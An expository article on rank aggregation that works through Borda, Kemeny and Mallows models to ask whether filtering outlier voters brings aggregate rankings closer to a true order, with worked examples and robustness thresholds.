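# Outlier voters in rank aggregation, and whether removing them brings the result closer to the truth

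## Ballots, aggregates and what counts as an outlier

Rank aggregation is the task of combining several rankings of the same items into one. Competition juries do it to turn judges' placings into a final order, and search services do it to merge results from several engines. Companies do it when they pay online workers to compare products or a language model's answers. The mathematical study of the problem began in eighteenth-century France with Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, and it now draws on both voting theory and statistics.

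In most groups a few voters disagree strongly with the rest, and a common remedy is to drop them before combining the rankings. This makes sense if the voters who disagree most are also wrong most often, but that assumption can be false.

### From ballots to an aggregate

A ballot is one voter's ranking of all the items, from best to worst. An aggregate is the single ranking that a rule produces from all the ballots. The usual measure of the distance between two rankings is the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of items they order differently. Four items make six pairs, so the distance between two rankings of four items ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 6, when one is the reverse of the other.

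Suppose seven voters rank four items. Five of them submit A, B, C, D and the other two submit B, C, D, A. Both rankings put B above C above D, but they differ on the three pairs that involve A, so the distance between them is 3.

The Borda count gives each item points for its place on each ballot and ranks the items by total points. With four items, first place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0. A gets 15 points from the five majority voters and none from the two dissenters. B gets 10 and 6, for a total of 16. C totals 9 and D totals 2, so the Borda aggregate is B, A, C, D, an order that no voter submitted.

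The Kemeny consensus is the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to all the ballots. For A, B, C, D that total is 6, since the five majority ballots add nothing and each dissenting ballot adds 3. For Borda's B, A, C, D it is 9, and for the dissenters' own order it is 15. None of the 24 possible orders has a total below 6, so the Kemeny aggregate is A, B, C, D. Young (1994) explains in *Optimal Group Decisions* that when the majority preferences contain no cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), the Kemeny order is the one that agrees with the majority on every pair. Here A beats each rival by five votes to two. When majorities are cyclic, no known method of finding the Kemeny order stays fast as the number of items grows.

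Copeland's rule scores each item by the number of rivals it beats in pairwise majority votes minus the number that beat it. Median rank sorts the items by the middle value of the places they received. Both give A, B, C, D here, so only Borda gives a different order.

The five majority voters each give A one point more than B, for a total of five, while the two dissenters each give B three points more than A, for a total of six. In comparing A with B, a dissenter's ballot therefore counts three times as much as a majority voter's, only because the dissenter also placed C and D above A. Young finds a similar flaw in the rule that minimises the sum of squared distances to the ballots, which acts as a kind of mean, where Kemeny's acts as a kind of median. Squaring puts a lot of weight on extreme ballots. On the seven ballots, this rule also picks B, A, C, D, with a sum of 13 against 18 for A,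 B, C, D.

The two dissenters are the obvious candidates for removal. Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019), in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, define a voter's disparity as the average distance to all the other voters. Each dissenter is 3 away from five voters and 0 away from one, so their disparity is 2.5. Each majority voter is 0 away from four and 3 away from two, so their disparity is 1. Filtering means removing outlier voters before aggregating, and weighting means keeping every voter but counting some more than others. With the two dissenters filtered out, every rule above returns A, B, C, D.

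Here, an outlier voter is one whose ballot lies unusually far from the other ballots or from the aggregate, whether or not the voter is wrong. Statisticians often use "outlier" to imply that an observation is suspect. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016), a study of crowdsourced ranking, uses Hawkins's definition, in which an outlier deviates so much that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. But a different mechanism may be a better one. Meir and colleagues distinguish a voter's disparity, or distance from the other voters, from the voter's fault level, or expected distance from the truth. Anyone with the ballots can compute disparity, but computing fault level requires knowing the truth. Meir and colleagues prove that under certain conditions expected disparity rises with fault level.

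### Two aims of voting

Whether there is a true result to recover depends on why people are voting. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) describe two views. In the first, preferences are idiosyncratic, and the aim is to find a compromise that serves the group well. In the second, some candidates really are better than others, ballots are noisy estimates of which ones are better, and the aim is to identify them.

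A standard test dataset in the field contains 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Someone who ranks eel last has not made a mistake. Removing that person would make the remaining voters look more united, but no one could say the new aggregate was more accurate, because there is no correct order outside the ballots to compare it with. People can still defend or oppose the removal on grounds of fairness.

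Other tasks do have a true order, a correct ranking against which an aggregate can be scored. Volzhanin, Hahn and colleagues (2017), in *Rank Aggregation and Belief Revision Dynamics*, asked people to rank four cities by population. A true order can also exist without anybody knowing it. In Young's example, people vote on three crime policies. They all want the largest fall in crime per dollar but disagree about which policy would achieve it. Whether removing outlier voters brings a result closer to the truth has an answer only when a true order exists. Many real panels mix judgment with taste, so for them the question has only a partial answer.

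### A model of noisy ballots

To reason from ballots back to a true order one needs some account of how voters go wrong. The best-known account starts from Condorcet. A voter compares every pair of items and gets each comparison right with the same probability p, which is above one half. If the answers form a cycle, the voter starts again. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) points out that this procedure is equivalent to the Mallows model, which statisticians usually write in terms of distance:

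probability of a ballot = φ^d / Z

Here d is the ballot's Kendall tau distance from the true order, φ (phi) is a number between 0 and 1, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each swapped pair multiplies a ballot's probability by φ, which equals (1 − p)/p. Every voter submits the true order when φ = 0, and all ballots are equally likely when φ = 1, as if the voters knew nothing. With four items and φ = 1/2, a voter submits the exact true order about 20% of the time, each of the three orders one swap away about 10% of the time, and the complete reverse about 0.3% of the time.

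*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) sets out the link to Kemeny. If the voters err independently and share the same φ, the probability of the whole set of ballots is the product of their separate probabilities, which equals φ raised to the total distance, divided by a constant that is the same for every candidate order. Since φ is below 1, the order that makes the ballots most probable is the one with the smallest total distance. The Kemeny consensus is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true order when all voters are equally good. In the seven-ballot example, with φ = 1/2, the ballots are 8 times as probable when the true order is A, B, C, D as when it is Borda's order, and 512 times as probable as when it is the dissenters' order.

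Those odds hold only if the voters are equally good. Young shows that when voters differ in accuracy, the best estimate weights each voter by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's accuracy, so a voter who is right 90% of the time counts about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. Suppose the two dissenters are the 90% voters and the other five are the 60% voters. The dissenters then have a combined weight of 10.8 against 5 for the others, and the most likely true order becomes B, C, D, A, even though the ballots are the same.

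The right rule also depends on how the errors are distributed. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the Borda count is a maximum-likelihood estimate under a different model of independent, equally accurate voters. By their formula, the seven ballots are 4/3 times as probable under B, A, C, D as under A, B, C, D, which only slightly favors the first order. Volzhanin and colleagues tested several rules by simulation, giving each simulated judge a 10% chance of submitting the correct order of four items. When the wrong ballots were all right next to the true order, sorting by average rank (in effect the Borda count) was the most accurate rule. When all 23 wrong orders were equally likely, average rank came last and picking the most frequent ballot came first. The simulations varied the rule and the errors but did not filter or weight the judges.

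### Four kinds of outlier voter

A ballot can lie far from the others for quite different reasons.

A random voter fills in a ballot without regard to the items. On paid crowdsourcing platforms, such workers are usually called spammers and may be trying to earn the fee as fast as possible. Compared with any fixed order, a random ballot reverses half the pairs on average, or 3 out of 6 for four items. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) rate workers' reliability on a scale from 0 for a random worker to 1 for an ideal one. In their model, the probability that a worker prefers one item to another depends on the difference in quality between the items multiplied by the worker's reliability, so a worker with reliability 0 is equally likely to prefer either item.

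The reversed voter ranks the items upside down. This is the −1 end of the same scale, where the worker tends to prefer the worse item. Shejole and colleagues have malicious workers in mind, but an honest voter who takes 1 to mean "worst" produces the same ballot. A reversed voter does, in a sense, know the order, and Shejole and colleagues' method uses that information. It estimates each worker's reliability along with the quality of the items and removes nobody, so it is a form of weighting, with weights that can be negative.

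A voter who pushes one item ranks the others sincerely but moves that item up or down, out of favouritism or a grudge. Shejole and colleagues describe related models of biased evaluators, including one in which each evaluator adds a personal bonus or penalty to every item in a certain group. A voter who pushes one item is harder to spot than a random one. Lifting the last of ten items to the top swaps 9 of the 45 pairs, while a random ballot swaps 22.5 on average, but all 9 swaps involve the same item. Such voters may also act together. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, calls colluding annotators particularly challenging because their errors are not independent. It reports that methods for handling them treat them as outliers and try to filter them out.

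An outlier can also be an accurate voter among mistaken ones. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) opens with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg, and the people who know it are the outliers. Hosseini and colleagues note that the Mallows model and its relatives all assume a voter is at least slightly more likely to report the right answer than a wrong one, so methods built on these models can fail when most of the crowd is misinformed. This is the only kind of outlier that is plainly a mistake to remove.

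The two dissenting ballots are identical, which is unlikely if the voters ranked at random, since two random ballots match only one time in 24. Both follow the majority's order with A moved from the top to the bottom, rather than reversing it to D, C, B, A. Two voters with a shared grudge against A would submit exactly these ballots, and so would two voters who know something about A that the other five do not. Distinguishing between these two explanations matters most, because removing the ballots helps in the first case and hurts in the second.

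### The same ballots under different truths

The table scores the aggregates of the seven-ballot example, before and after filtering, by their Kendall tau distance from the true order.

| Aggregate | Error if the true order is A, B, C, D | Error if the true order is B, C, D, A |
|---|---|---|
| Borda, all seven ballots (B, A, C, D) | 1 | 2 |
| Borda, dissenters removed (A, B, C, D) | 0 | 3 |
| Kemeny, with or without the dissenters (A, B, C, D) | 0 | 3 |

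Filtering cuts Borda's error from 1 swapped pair to 0 if the majority is right, but raises it from 2 to 3 if the dissenters are right. It doesn't change the Kemeny aggregate, which already matched the majority on every pair. The ballots, the disparities and the decision to filter are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the ballots alone whether filtering helped.

Suppose, as a third case, that the true order is B, A, C, D. Each majority voter is then 1 swap from the truth and each dissenter is 2 swaps away, so the outliers are the less accurate voters. But the Borda count over all seven ballots returns the true order, and removing the dissenters raises its error from 0 to 1. The majority places A too high and the dissenters place it too low, and these errors cancel when the scores are summed. Showing that outliers are less accurate than other voters is therefore not enough to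 show that removing them improves the aggregate.

Further evidence has to come from outside the single set of ballots, for example from repeated judgments by the same voter. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) filters out low-quality workers, but it looks at agreement across a worker's annotations. Its stated aim is to find workers who constantly disagree, not to punish dissent from the majority. This protects a good worker who occasionally dissents, but not an expert on a subject that the crowd consistently gets wrong.

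Hosseini and colleagues use a second question that asks voters to predict how the others will vote. In their Philadelphia example, 60% of the crowd says yes. The yes-voters expect 90% to agree with them, while the no-voters, who know how common the mistake is, expect 60% to say yes. The average prediction is 78% yes. The actual share is lower, so the method picks "no", against the majority and without removing any voters.

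## How far a few voters can move a Borda or Kemeny ranking

Removing outlier voters can matter only if their ballots were affecting the aggregate ranking. How much a few ballots can move that ranking depends on the rule and on where those ballots disagree with the rest, and their overall disagreement is a poor guide to how much they move it.

### The pull of one ballot

With m items, adding or removing a ballot that ranks one item first and another last changes the gap between their Borda totals by m − 1 points, or 7 points for eight items. Kemeny consensus depends only on the pairwise majority margins, each of which is the number of voters who prefer one item to another minus the number who prefer the reverse. Adding or removing one ballot changes the margin between two items by exactly 1, however many items the voter ranks between them.

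At least under Borda, removing a voter can flip two items only if the voter ranked them in the same order as the aggregate. Suppose the aggregate has X above Y. Removing a voter who had Y above X widens X's lead, while removing one who had X above Y narrows it. In the seven-ballot example, A overtook B when the two dissenters were removed because both had B above A, as the Borda aggregate did.

A single vote can still decide the whole ranking under both rules when the others are evenly split. If ten voters submit some order and ten submit its exact reverse, every pair is tied, and so are all the Borda totals, so the result is whatever order a twenty-first voter submits. Liu and Moitra (2021) write in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* that one outlying sample can usually corrupt a maximum-likelihood estimate badly. For Kemeny, this is true of close votes like this one,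 but not of a large electorate in which every margin is a sizeable share of the votes.

### Removing a voter who reverses the aggregate

Under both Borda and Kemeny, removing a voter whose ballot is the exact reverse of the aggregate never changes the aggregate, even though that voter looks the most suspicious.

Let S_i be the Borda total of item i, with the items numbered 1 to m in the order of the aggregate. The reversed ballot gives item i i − 1 points. If item i ranks above item j, removing the ballot increases the gap between them from S_i − S_j to S_i − S_j + (j − i), so the order stays the same.

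For Kemeny, call the aggregate a and let r be any rival ranking. The rival's deficit is its total distance to all the ballots minus the total for a, and it cannot be negative, because a has the smallest total. Removing a ballot v takes d(r, v) off the rival's total and d(a, v) off the aggregate's, so

new deficit of r = old deficit of r + d(a, v) − d(r, v)

If v is the exact reverse of a, then d(a, v) is m(m − 1)/2, the largest possible distance, and every other ranking is closer to v than a is. Removing v therefore increases all the deficits, and a remains the consensus. If a was tied with another ranking, the removal breaks the tie in favour of a.

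The same formula covers every other ballot. Removing a ballot helps a rival ranking only if the ballot was closer to the aggregate than to the rival. Jain and Thakur (2026), in *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation*, give an example in which three of six voters submit a, b, c, two submit a, c, b, and one submits c, b, a. The rankings a, b, c and a, c, b tie for the Kemeny consensus, each with a total distance of 5. Removing the outlier, who submitted c, b, a, makes a, b, c the only consensus. Removing one of the a, b, c voters instead makes a, c, b the only consensus. Dropping a mainstream voter can therefore change a close result as easily as dropping an outlier.

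Filtering might be meant to bring the ballots closer to a ranking or to make that ranking the consensus, and the example also shows that the first can happen without the second. Removing the outlier reduces the total distance between a, c, b and the remaining ballots from 5 to 3, but a, c, b no longer ties for first. Removing an a, b, c voter instead reduces the total only to 4, yet a, c, b wins.

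Jain and Thakur give a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether deleting a limited number of ballots can bring a chosen ranking's total distance below a target. Deciding whether deletions can make that ranking the Kemeny consensus appears much harder. They list a conjecture by Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra that this second problem is complete for a complexity class believed to lie beyond NP. This difficulty would do little to stop the organiser of a small panel from rigging the result by choosing whom to exclude, because ten judges have only 1,024 subsets and a computer can try them all.

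### Ordinary voters with a fraction of outliers

The thresholds below show how many outliers it takes to overturn a true order. They are new calculations from the Mallows model, not results from a published study. A fraction 1 − e of the voters are ordinary and draw their ballots independently from a Mallows model with the same φ. The remaining fraction e are outliers. The electorate is large enough for averages to determine the result.

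The starting point is h(d), the probability that an ordinary voter correctly orders two items that stand d places apart in the true order. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, point out that adding an item at the bottom of the true order leaves the relations among the other items intact. By symmetry the same goes for the top, so h depends on d alone and not on m. They also quote a formula by Diaconis and Ram for the expected number of swapped pairs in a ballot of m items:

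E(m) = mφ/(1 − φ) − [the sum of iφ^i/(1 − φ^i) for i = 1 to m]

From this one can work out h. Extending a list from d items to d + 1 adds E(d + 1) − E(d) swapped pairs on average. That number is the sum of the probabilities that the new bottom item overtakes the items 1, 2, and so on up to d places above it. Extending the list from d − 1 items to d gives the same sum without its last term. The difference between the two is 1 − h(d), and simplifying gives

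h(d) = (d + 1)/(1 − φ^(d+1)) − d/(1 − φ^d)

For neighbours this reduces to 1/(1 + φ), which Le Caillec and colleagues also use. With φ = 1/2, an ordinary voter correctly orders neighbours 66.7% of the time, items two places apart 76.2%, and items seven places apart 97.6%.

Borda depends on expected ranks. An item's rank is one plus the number of items above it, so the expected gap between the true number i and number i + 1 is a sum of pairwise probabilities. The two items' own comparison contributes 2h(1) − 1. An item k places above number i is k + 1 places above number i + 1, so it contributes h(k + 1) − h(k). Over the i − 1 items above, these differences collapse to h(i) − h(1). The items below contribute h(m − i) − h(1) in the same way. Altogether,

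expected gap between items i and i + 1 = h(i) + h(m − i) − 1

Since h is always above one half, the gap is positive. For φ = 1/2 and m = 8, it is 0.643 for the top two items, rises to 0.789 in the middle of the order, and falls to 0.643 for the bottom two. D denotes the smallest of these gaps.

An ordinary voter therefore gives the better of the top two items an average lead of D = 0.643 Borda points. In majority terms the average lead is 1/3 of a vote, because the voter gets the pair right two times in three and wrong one time in three. An outlier's ballot pulls the other way. The outliers prevail once their share exceeds

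lead / (lead + pull)

A voter who ranks at random favours neither item in a pair on average, so in a large electorate random voters never overturn the true order under Borda or Kemeny, whatever their share short of 100%. They do add variance, which matters in smaller groups. With 100 voters, half of them random, the majority puts a given pair of neighbouring items in the wrong order about 4% of the time. Removing exactly the 50 random voters, if they could be identified, would reduce this to below 1%, a slightly bigger improvement than doubling the electorate would bring.

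**Reversed ballots.** Suppose every outlier submits the exact reverse of the true order. Each outlier then shifts the comparison between two neighbouring items by one Borda point, or one vote, in the wrong direction. Borda fails when the share of outliers exceeds D/(1 + D), which is 39%, and pairwise majorities fail when it exceeds (1 − φ)/2, which is 25%. Once a majority between neighbours reverses, Kemeny goes wrong too, since swapping those neighbours lowers the total distance. Borda tolerates more outliers because an ordinary ballot puts the top two items 1.93 places apart on average, whichever it ranks first, while a reversed ballot puts them only one place apart.

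**Targeted ballots.** Suppose the outliers place the second-best item first and the best item last, with the rest in their true order. Each such ballot gives the second-best item m − 1 = 7 more Borda points than the best item, but only one pairwise vote over it. Borda fails when the outliers' share exceeds D/(D + m − 1) = 8.4%, so 85 of them in an electorate of 1,000 are enough to put the best item second or lower. Kemeny's threshold is still 25%. Offsetting one such ballot takes about eleven ordinary voters under Borda, compared with about three under majority voting.

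So neither rule is more robust against every kind of outlier. The table gives the thresholds for φ = 1/2 and eight items, and the average distance between each kind of ballot and an ordinary voter's ballot. Two ordinary voters disagree on the order of 8.0 of the 28 pairs on average.

| Outliers' ballots | Average distance from an ordinary ballot | Borda fails above | Kemeny fails above |
|---|---|---|---|
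| Random | 14.0 | never | never |
| Exact reverse of the true order | 22.7 | 39% | 25% |
| Second-best item first, best item last | 10.4 | 8.4% | 25% |

Of the three kinds of ballot, targeted ballots do Borda the most damage and are the least conspicuous. A targeted ballot differs from the true order on 7 pairs, and about 30% of ordinary ballots differ on at least that many. A filter that removed the voters with the highest disparity would tend to remove random voters, who do no harm on average, well before targeted ones.

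"Fails" in the table means that at least one pair of neighbours comes out in the wrong order. With reversed ballots just above 25%, Kemeny returns 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, which is wrong on four pairs out of 28. The exact reverse of the true order does not match the true order's total distance to the ballots until 38% of them are reversed. Borda still returns the true order at 38%, but its errors then grow quickly. Above 39% it reverses the order of the top two items and of the bottom two, and above 44% it returns the exact reverse of the truth.

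The thresholds also depend on how noisy the ordinary voters are and on the number of items. With φ = 0.8 and eight items, reversed ballots defeat Borda at 24% and Kemeny at 10%, and targeted ballots defeat Borda at about 4%. If φ stays at 1/2 and the list grows to 20 items, Borda's threshold for targeted ballots drops to 3.4% while Kemeny's remains 25%. But keeping φ fixed overstates Kemeny's advantage. Boehmer and colleagues show that with φ fixed, ballots become relatively closer to the true order as items are added, which does not happen in real ranking data. They recommend raising φ with the number of items so that the expected share of swapped pairs stays the same. For 20 items that means a φ of about 0.71, and the thresholds become 3% for Borda and 15% for Kemeny.

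### Where every rule fails

Pairwise majorities withstand any outliers who make up less than (1 − φ)/2 of the voters, since no ballot can shift a margin by more than one vote. No cleverer rule or filter can do better against every kind of outlier. Liu and Moitra note that when two Mallows models are close enough, an adversary who controls part of the electorate can make one look like the other. This applies to two possible true orders that differ only in whether X is ranked just above Y or just below it.

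With φ = 1/2, let 75% of the electorate be ordinary voters and let X above Y be the true order. Ordinary voters who rank X above Y then make up 50% of the electorate, and those who rank Y above X make up 25%. The remaining 25% are outliers who vote as ordinary voters do, except that they always put Y above X, so the electorate is split evenly on the pair. If the true order were Y above X and the outliers always put X first, the mix of ballots would be identical. No rule, weighting scheme or filter that uses only the ballots can therefore recover the true order in both cases. The outliers would also hardly stand out by disparity, since they differ from an ordinary voter on 8.3 pairs on average, compared with 8.0 between two ordinary voters.

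Kemeny's 25% is therefore the best guarantee when the outliers can vote however they like. Borda's 39% holds only if the outliers submit exact reversals, which also makes them easy to spot.

Liu and Moitra want an estimator that also works when φ is close to 1 and majorities between neighbours are weak. They find the case where simple majorities suffice less interesting, because a typical ballot displaces each item by about 1/(1 − φ) places, so assuming that φ is well below 1 rules out much realistic disagreement. Their estimator is neither Borda nor Kemeny. They prove that its error, measured as the square root of the summed squared displacements of the items, is at most a constant times e log(1/e)/(1 − φ). This bound doesn't grow with the number of items, but it requires e below 10% and on the order of (m/e)² ballots, times logarithmic factors. For eight items and 5% outliers, (m/e)² alone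 is 25,600, so the guarantee could apply to a crowdsourcing platform but not to a jury.

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) gives a result on removing voters in a related problem, where voters compare pairs of items instead of ranking a whole list. The honest voters follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which each item has a score and beats another with a probability equal to its share of their combined score. The rest are "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for participants who may behave arbitrarily and collude. Rank-Centrality, a standard method, estimates the scores from a random walk between the items. Datar and colleagues prove that any constant fraction of Byzantine voters can spoil its estimates by always voting for the worse item.

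Datar and colleagues filter voters item by item. Several voters compare the same item with the same set of others, and the algorithm looks for groups of voters whose answers jointly favor or disfavor some subset of those others much more than the median voter's do. It removes these voters and runs Rank-Centrality on the remaining answers. Datar and colleagues prove that this works as long as Byzantine voters are a minority by some fixed margin, and that no algorithm can work for all scores once they make up half. This limit is consistent with the 25% above because the guarantee is only for approximately correct scores, so two items with nearly equal scores may still come out in the wrong order.

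Datar and colleagues' filter also deliberately leaves in some Byzantine voters. They argue that a voter who behaves badly but has little effect on the estimate may still supply useful answers elsewhere, and that an algorithm designed to identify every bad voter could discard those answers. They warn that the removal step is tied to Rank-Centrality and may not suit other methods, which would include Borda and Kemeny.

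### Breakdown functions

Statisticians usually describe robustness by a breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. Rankings cannot be arbitrarily far apart, so *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) uses a breakdown function instead. For each distance δ, the function gives the smallest share of ballots an adversary must change to move the aggregate ranking by at least δ.

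The upper bound for Kemeny comes from an attack that replaces ballots identical to the aggregate with its reverse. By the deficit formula, each replacement lowers a rival ranking's deficit by twice the rival's distance from the aggregate, so distant rivals gain fastest. In one example with four items, changing less than 5% of the distribution flipped more than half the pairs in the Kemeny ranking. In a comparison of Kemeny, Borda and a median rule based on how many places each item moves, none was the most robust at every δ.

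Goibert and colleagues also show that the size of the attack needed to change a Kemeny ranking depends on how the ballots are distributed. A small change is enough to reverse the ranking when the ballots are spread almost evenly over all rankings, but it takes a large attack to change the result when almost everyone submits the same ballot. The case in between is more worrying in practice. If nearly all voters submit one of two rankings that differ only in a single pair of neighbours, a few ballots decide the order of that pair, although the rest of the ranking is secure. Fake reviewers can exploit this to lift a product just above its closest competitors with little effort. Goibert and colleagues respond by allowing ties between close items in the aggregate ranking, without removing any voters.

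Le Caillec and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of ballots an adversary must change to alter the ranking, for any rule that averages a numerical encoding of the ballots and then sorts. The bound is the distance the average can move before the ranking changes, divided by twice the largest possible size of an encoded ballot. For Mallows voters with φ = 1/2 and eight items, their formulas give 1.6% for both Borda and Copeland's rule.

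This guarantee is very cautious. Copeland depends on pairwise majorities, and to reverse the majority between two neighbours the adversary must cut it from two thirds to one half, which takes about 17% of the ballots. This is lower than the earlier threshold of 25% because the adversary can choose to replace voters who had the pair right, whereas the earlier thresholds assume that outliers replace a random sample of voters. For Borda the true figure lies between 1.6% and the 8.4% of the targeted attack. Le Caillec and colleagues call the reversed ranking the worst-case perturbation and use it to test both rules. No ballot does more damage to pairwise majorities, but under Borda a targeted ballot has seven times as much effect on the top pair.

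### Guarantees without a model of the voters

The results so far assume the Mallows model or a similar one, but two others require no such model and hold for any number of voters.

Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer (2018), in *Byzantine Preferential Voting*, consider n voters of whom t are Byzantine, with t below n/3. They ask how much worse the result can be for the honest voters than the honest voters' own Kemeny ranking, measured by total distance to the honest ballots. This comparison does not require a true order. Suppose 20 of 100 voters are Byzantine, 50 honest voters submit one order, and the other 30 submit its reverse. If the Byzantine voters side with the 30, the vote splits 50 to 50, and nobody can tell which half contains them. Choosing the wrong order leaves 50 honest voters opposed to every pair in it instead of 30, so the total distance is 1.67 times what it should be. In general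 the ratio is k/(k − 2), where k = n/t, and it approaches 3 as the Byzantine share nears one third.

Melnyk and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can guarantee a better ratio than this one, and that computing the Kemeny ranking from all the ballots, including those of Byzantine voters, achieves it. So excluding suspicious voters can't improve the worst case. They also prove that the most damaging ballot a Byzantine voter can submit is the reverse of the honest voters' Kemeny ranking. For most sets of ballots, though, other ballots do equal damage, which makes it hard to identify the Byzantine voters. The worst case arises only when the honest voters are almost evenly divided. When they agree by a wide margin, 20 Byzantine voters in 100 don't change the result.

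Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2016), in *Voting rules as error-correcting codes*, assume that there is a true order and that the ballots lie at an average distance of at most t from it. They treat the ballots as garbled copies of one message and allow any errors within that limit, including the worst possible ones. They show that one can always find a ranking within 2t of the truth.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. If two rankings x and y each have an average distance to the ballots of at most t, then for every ballot v, d(x, y) is at most d(x, v) + d(v, y), and averaging over the ballots shows that d(x, y) is at most 2t. The true order has an average distance of at most t, so every ranking with an average distance of at most t is within 2t of the true order. This includes the Kemeny consensus, because no ranking has a smaller average distance to the ballots, and finding it doesn't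 require knowing t.

Procaccia and colleagues instead return the ranking whose greatest distance to any member of the collection is smallest. In their example, five voters rank three items: two submit a, b, c, and the others submit a, c, b, then b, a, c, then c, a, b. If t is 1.5, the true order must be a, b, c or a, c, b or b, a, c. Choosing a, b, c guarantees an error of at most one pair, which is less than the general bound of 2t, or 3 pairs. They prove that for the Kendall tau distance, no method can guarantee an error below roughly 2t in general. Finding the best ranking is computationally hard, but a fast method can pick a submitted ballot guaranteed to be within 3t of the true order.

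The 2t bound holds for five voters as well as for thousands, but it is loose. Ordinary voters with φ = 1/2 and eight items are wrong on 5.3 of the 28 pairs on average, so the bound allows an error of 10.6 pairs, even though a large electorate of such voters would make no error. A random ranking is wrong on 14 pairs on average. Once about 7.5% of the voters submit the reverse of the true order, 2t reaches 14 and the guarantee is no better than chance, but both Borda and Kemeny would still return the true order in a large electorate.

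The bound also applies to the ballots left after filtering, with t as the average error of their voters. Removing a voter tightens the bound only if that voter's error is above average.

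## When low agreement signals low accuracy

Meir and colleagues work out when disparity is a good substitute for the unknown fault level in a filter. They call their main theorem the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Accurate voters resemble each other because they are all close to the truth, while inaccurate voters make different mistakes and so lie far from the accurate voters and from one another. The argument fails if inaccurate voters make the same mistakes.

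### The theorem

It helps to express distances as shares of all pairs, so that a disparity of 2.5 pairs out of 6 becomes 0.42. The theorem is then

expected disparity = f + u − 2 × overlap

Here f is the voter's fault level, u is the average fault level of the population the voters come from, and the overlap is how far the voter's systematic errors coincide with the crowd's.

The proof starts by comparing two voters. For each pair of items, x is 1 if the first voter orders the pair wrongly and 0 if not, and y is the same for the second voter. The voters disagree on the pair exactly when (x − y)², which expands to x² + y² − 2xy, equals 1. Averaged over all pairs, the expected value of x² is the first voter's fault level and that of y² is the second's. The product xy is 1 only when both voters are wrong. If they err independently, the chance of this is the product of their separate chances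 of error. Averaging over all possible second voters turns the second fault level into u and the product into the overlap.

In the general theorem, which also covers numerical answers, the overlap is the inner product of the voter's bias (the average error, with its direction) and the crowd's average bias. Numerical guesses can be too high as often as too low, so the overlap can be zero, and disparity is then f + u. But in a ranking, a voter can get a pair wrong in only one way, so the overlap is the average over all pairs of the voter's chance of error times the crowd's.

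If a voter is equally likely to get any pair wrong, the overlap is u × f, and the theorem becomes

expected disparity = u + (1 − 2u) f

This version assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. It is only approximate for Mallows ballots, because in the equivalent Condorcet model voters start again if their answers form a cycle, which makes the errors dependent. The approximation is good. With four items and φ = 1/2, two ordinary voters disagree on 38.8% of pairs, and the formula gives 39.7%.

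Suppose the average voter gets 30% of pairs wrong (u = 0.3). A voter who gets 10% wrong (f = 0.1) then has an expected disparity of 0.34, and a random voter, who gets half wrong (f = 0.5), has 0.50, so the worse voter stands out. If u = 0.6, their expected disparities are 0.58 and 0.50, and the better voter looks like the outlier. The random voter's expected disparity is 0.50 whatever u is, which is unusually high in an accurate crowd and unusually low in a misinformed one.

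The ballots alone are not enough to tell whether a crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong. The formula gives an average disparity of 2u(1 − u), which is 0.42 for both u = 0.3 and u = 0.7. Reversing the true order turns every f into 1 − f and leaves every disparity unchanged. Meir and colleagues estimate u by taking the smaller of the two solutions, which amounts to assuming that the crowd is right more often than not.

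### Crowds that share a mistake

Even if the average fault level is below one half, low agreement may not signal low accuracy when voters make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of seven ballots, five rank A, B, C, D and two rank B, C, D, A. If the two dissenters are right, each majority voter is wrong on three of the six pairs and each dissenter on none, so the average fault level u is only 0.36. With the average fault taken over the other six voters each time, the formula gives a disparity of 0.42 for a dissenter and 0.50 for a majority voter. The actual disparities are 0.42 and 0.17, because the five majority voters are all wrong on the same three pairs and so agree with one another.

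A voter who switches from the right order to the wrong one on a pair moves away from everyone who has the pair right and towards everyone who has it wrong. The error therefore raises the voter's disparity when most of the other voters have the pair right, and lowers it when most have it wrong.

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, studied yes/no decisions, for which the formula is the same. They prove that the more accurate of two people has the higher expected agreement with the others, provided that the others are right more than half the time on average. In their simulations of groups of ten, this link weakened when people's decisions were correlated or when each person made as few as ten decisions, but it disappeared only when both conditions were extreme. They add that the link can fail, even in a crowd that is right on average,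 if the correlations differ between groups of people or kinds of case. The seven ballots are an example.

Kurvers and colleagues then checked the link against known answers. The rank correlation between a person's agreement with others and that person's accuracy was 0.56 among 101 radiologists reading mammograms and 0.83 among 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions. It was 0.84 among 90 forecasters of political events, and also among 99 people judging which of two cities was larger. People selected for agreeing most with the others on one set of cases did better than average on other cases. This tests filtering, but on yes/no answers rather than rankings. The average person did well above chance in all four datasets. In individual cases, agreement went with accuracy where most people were right, but not where most were wrong.

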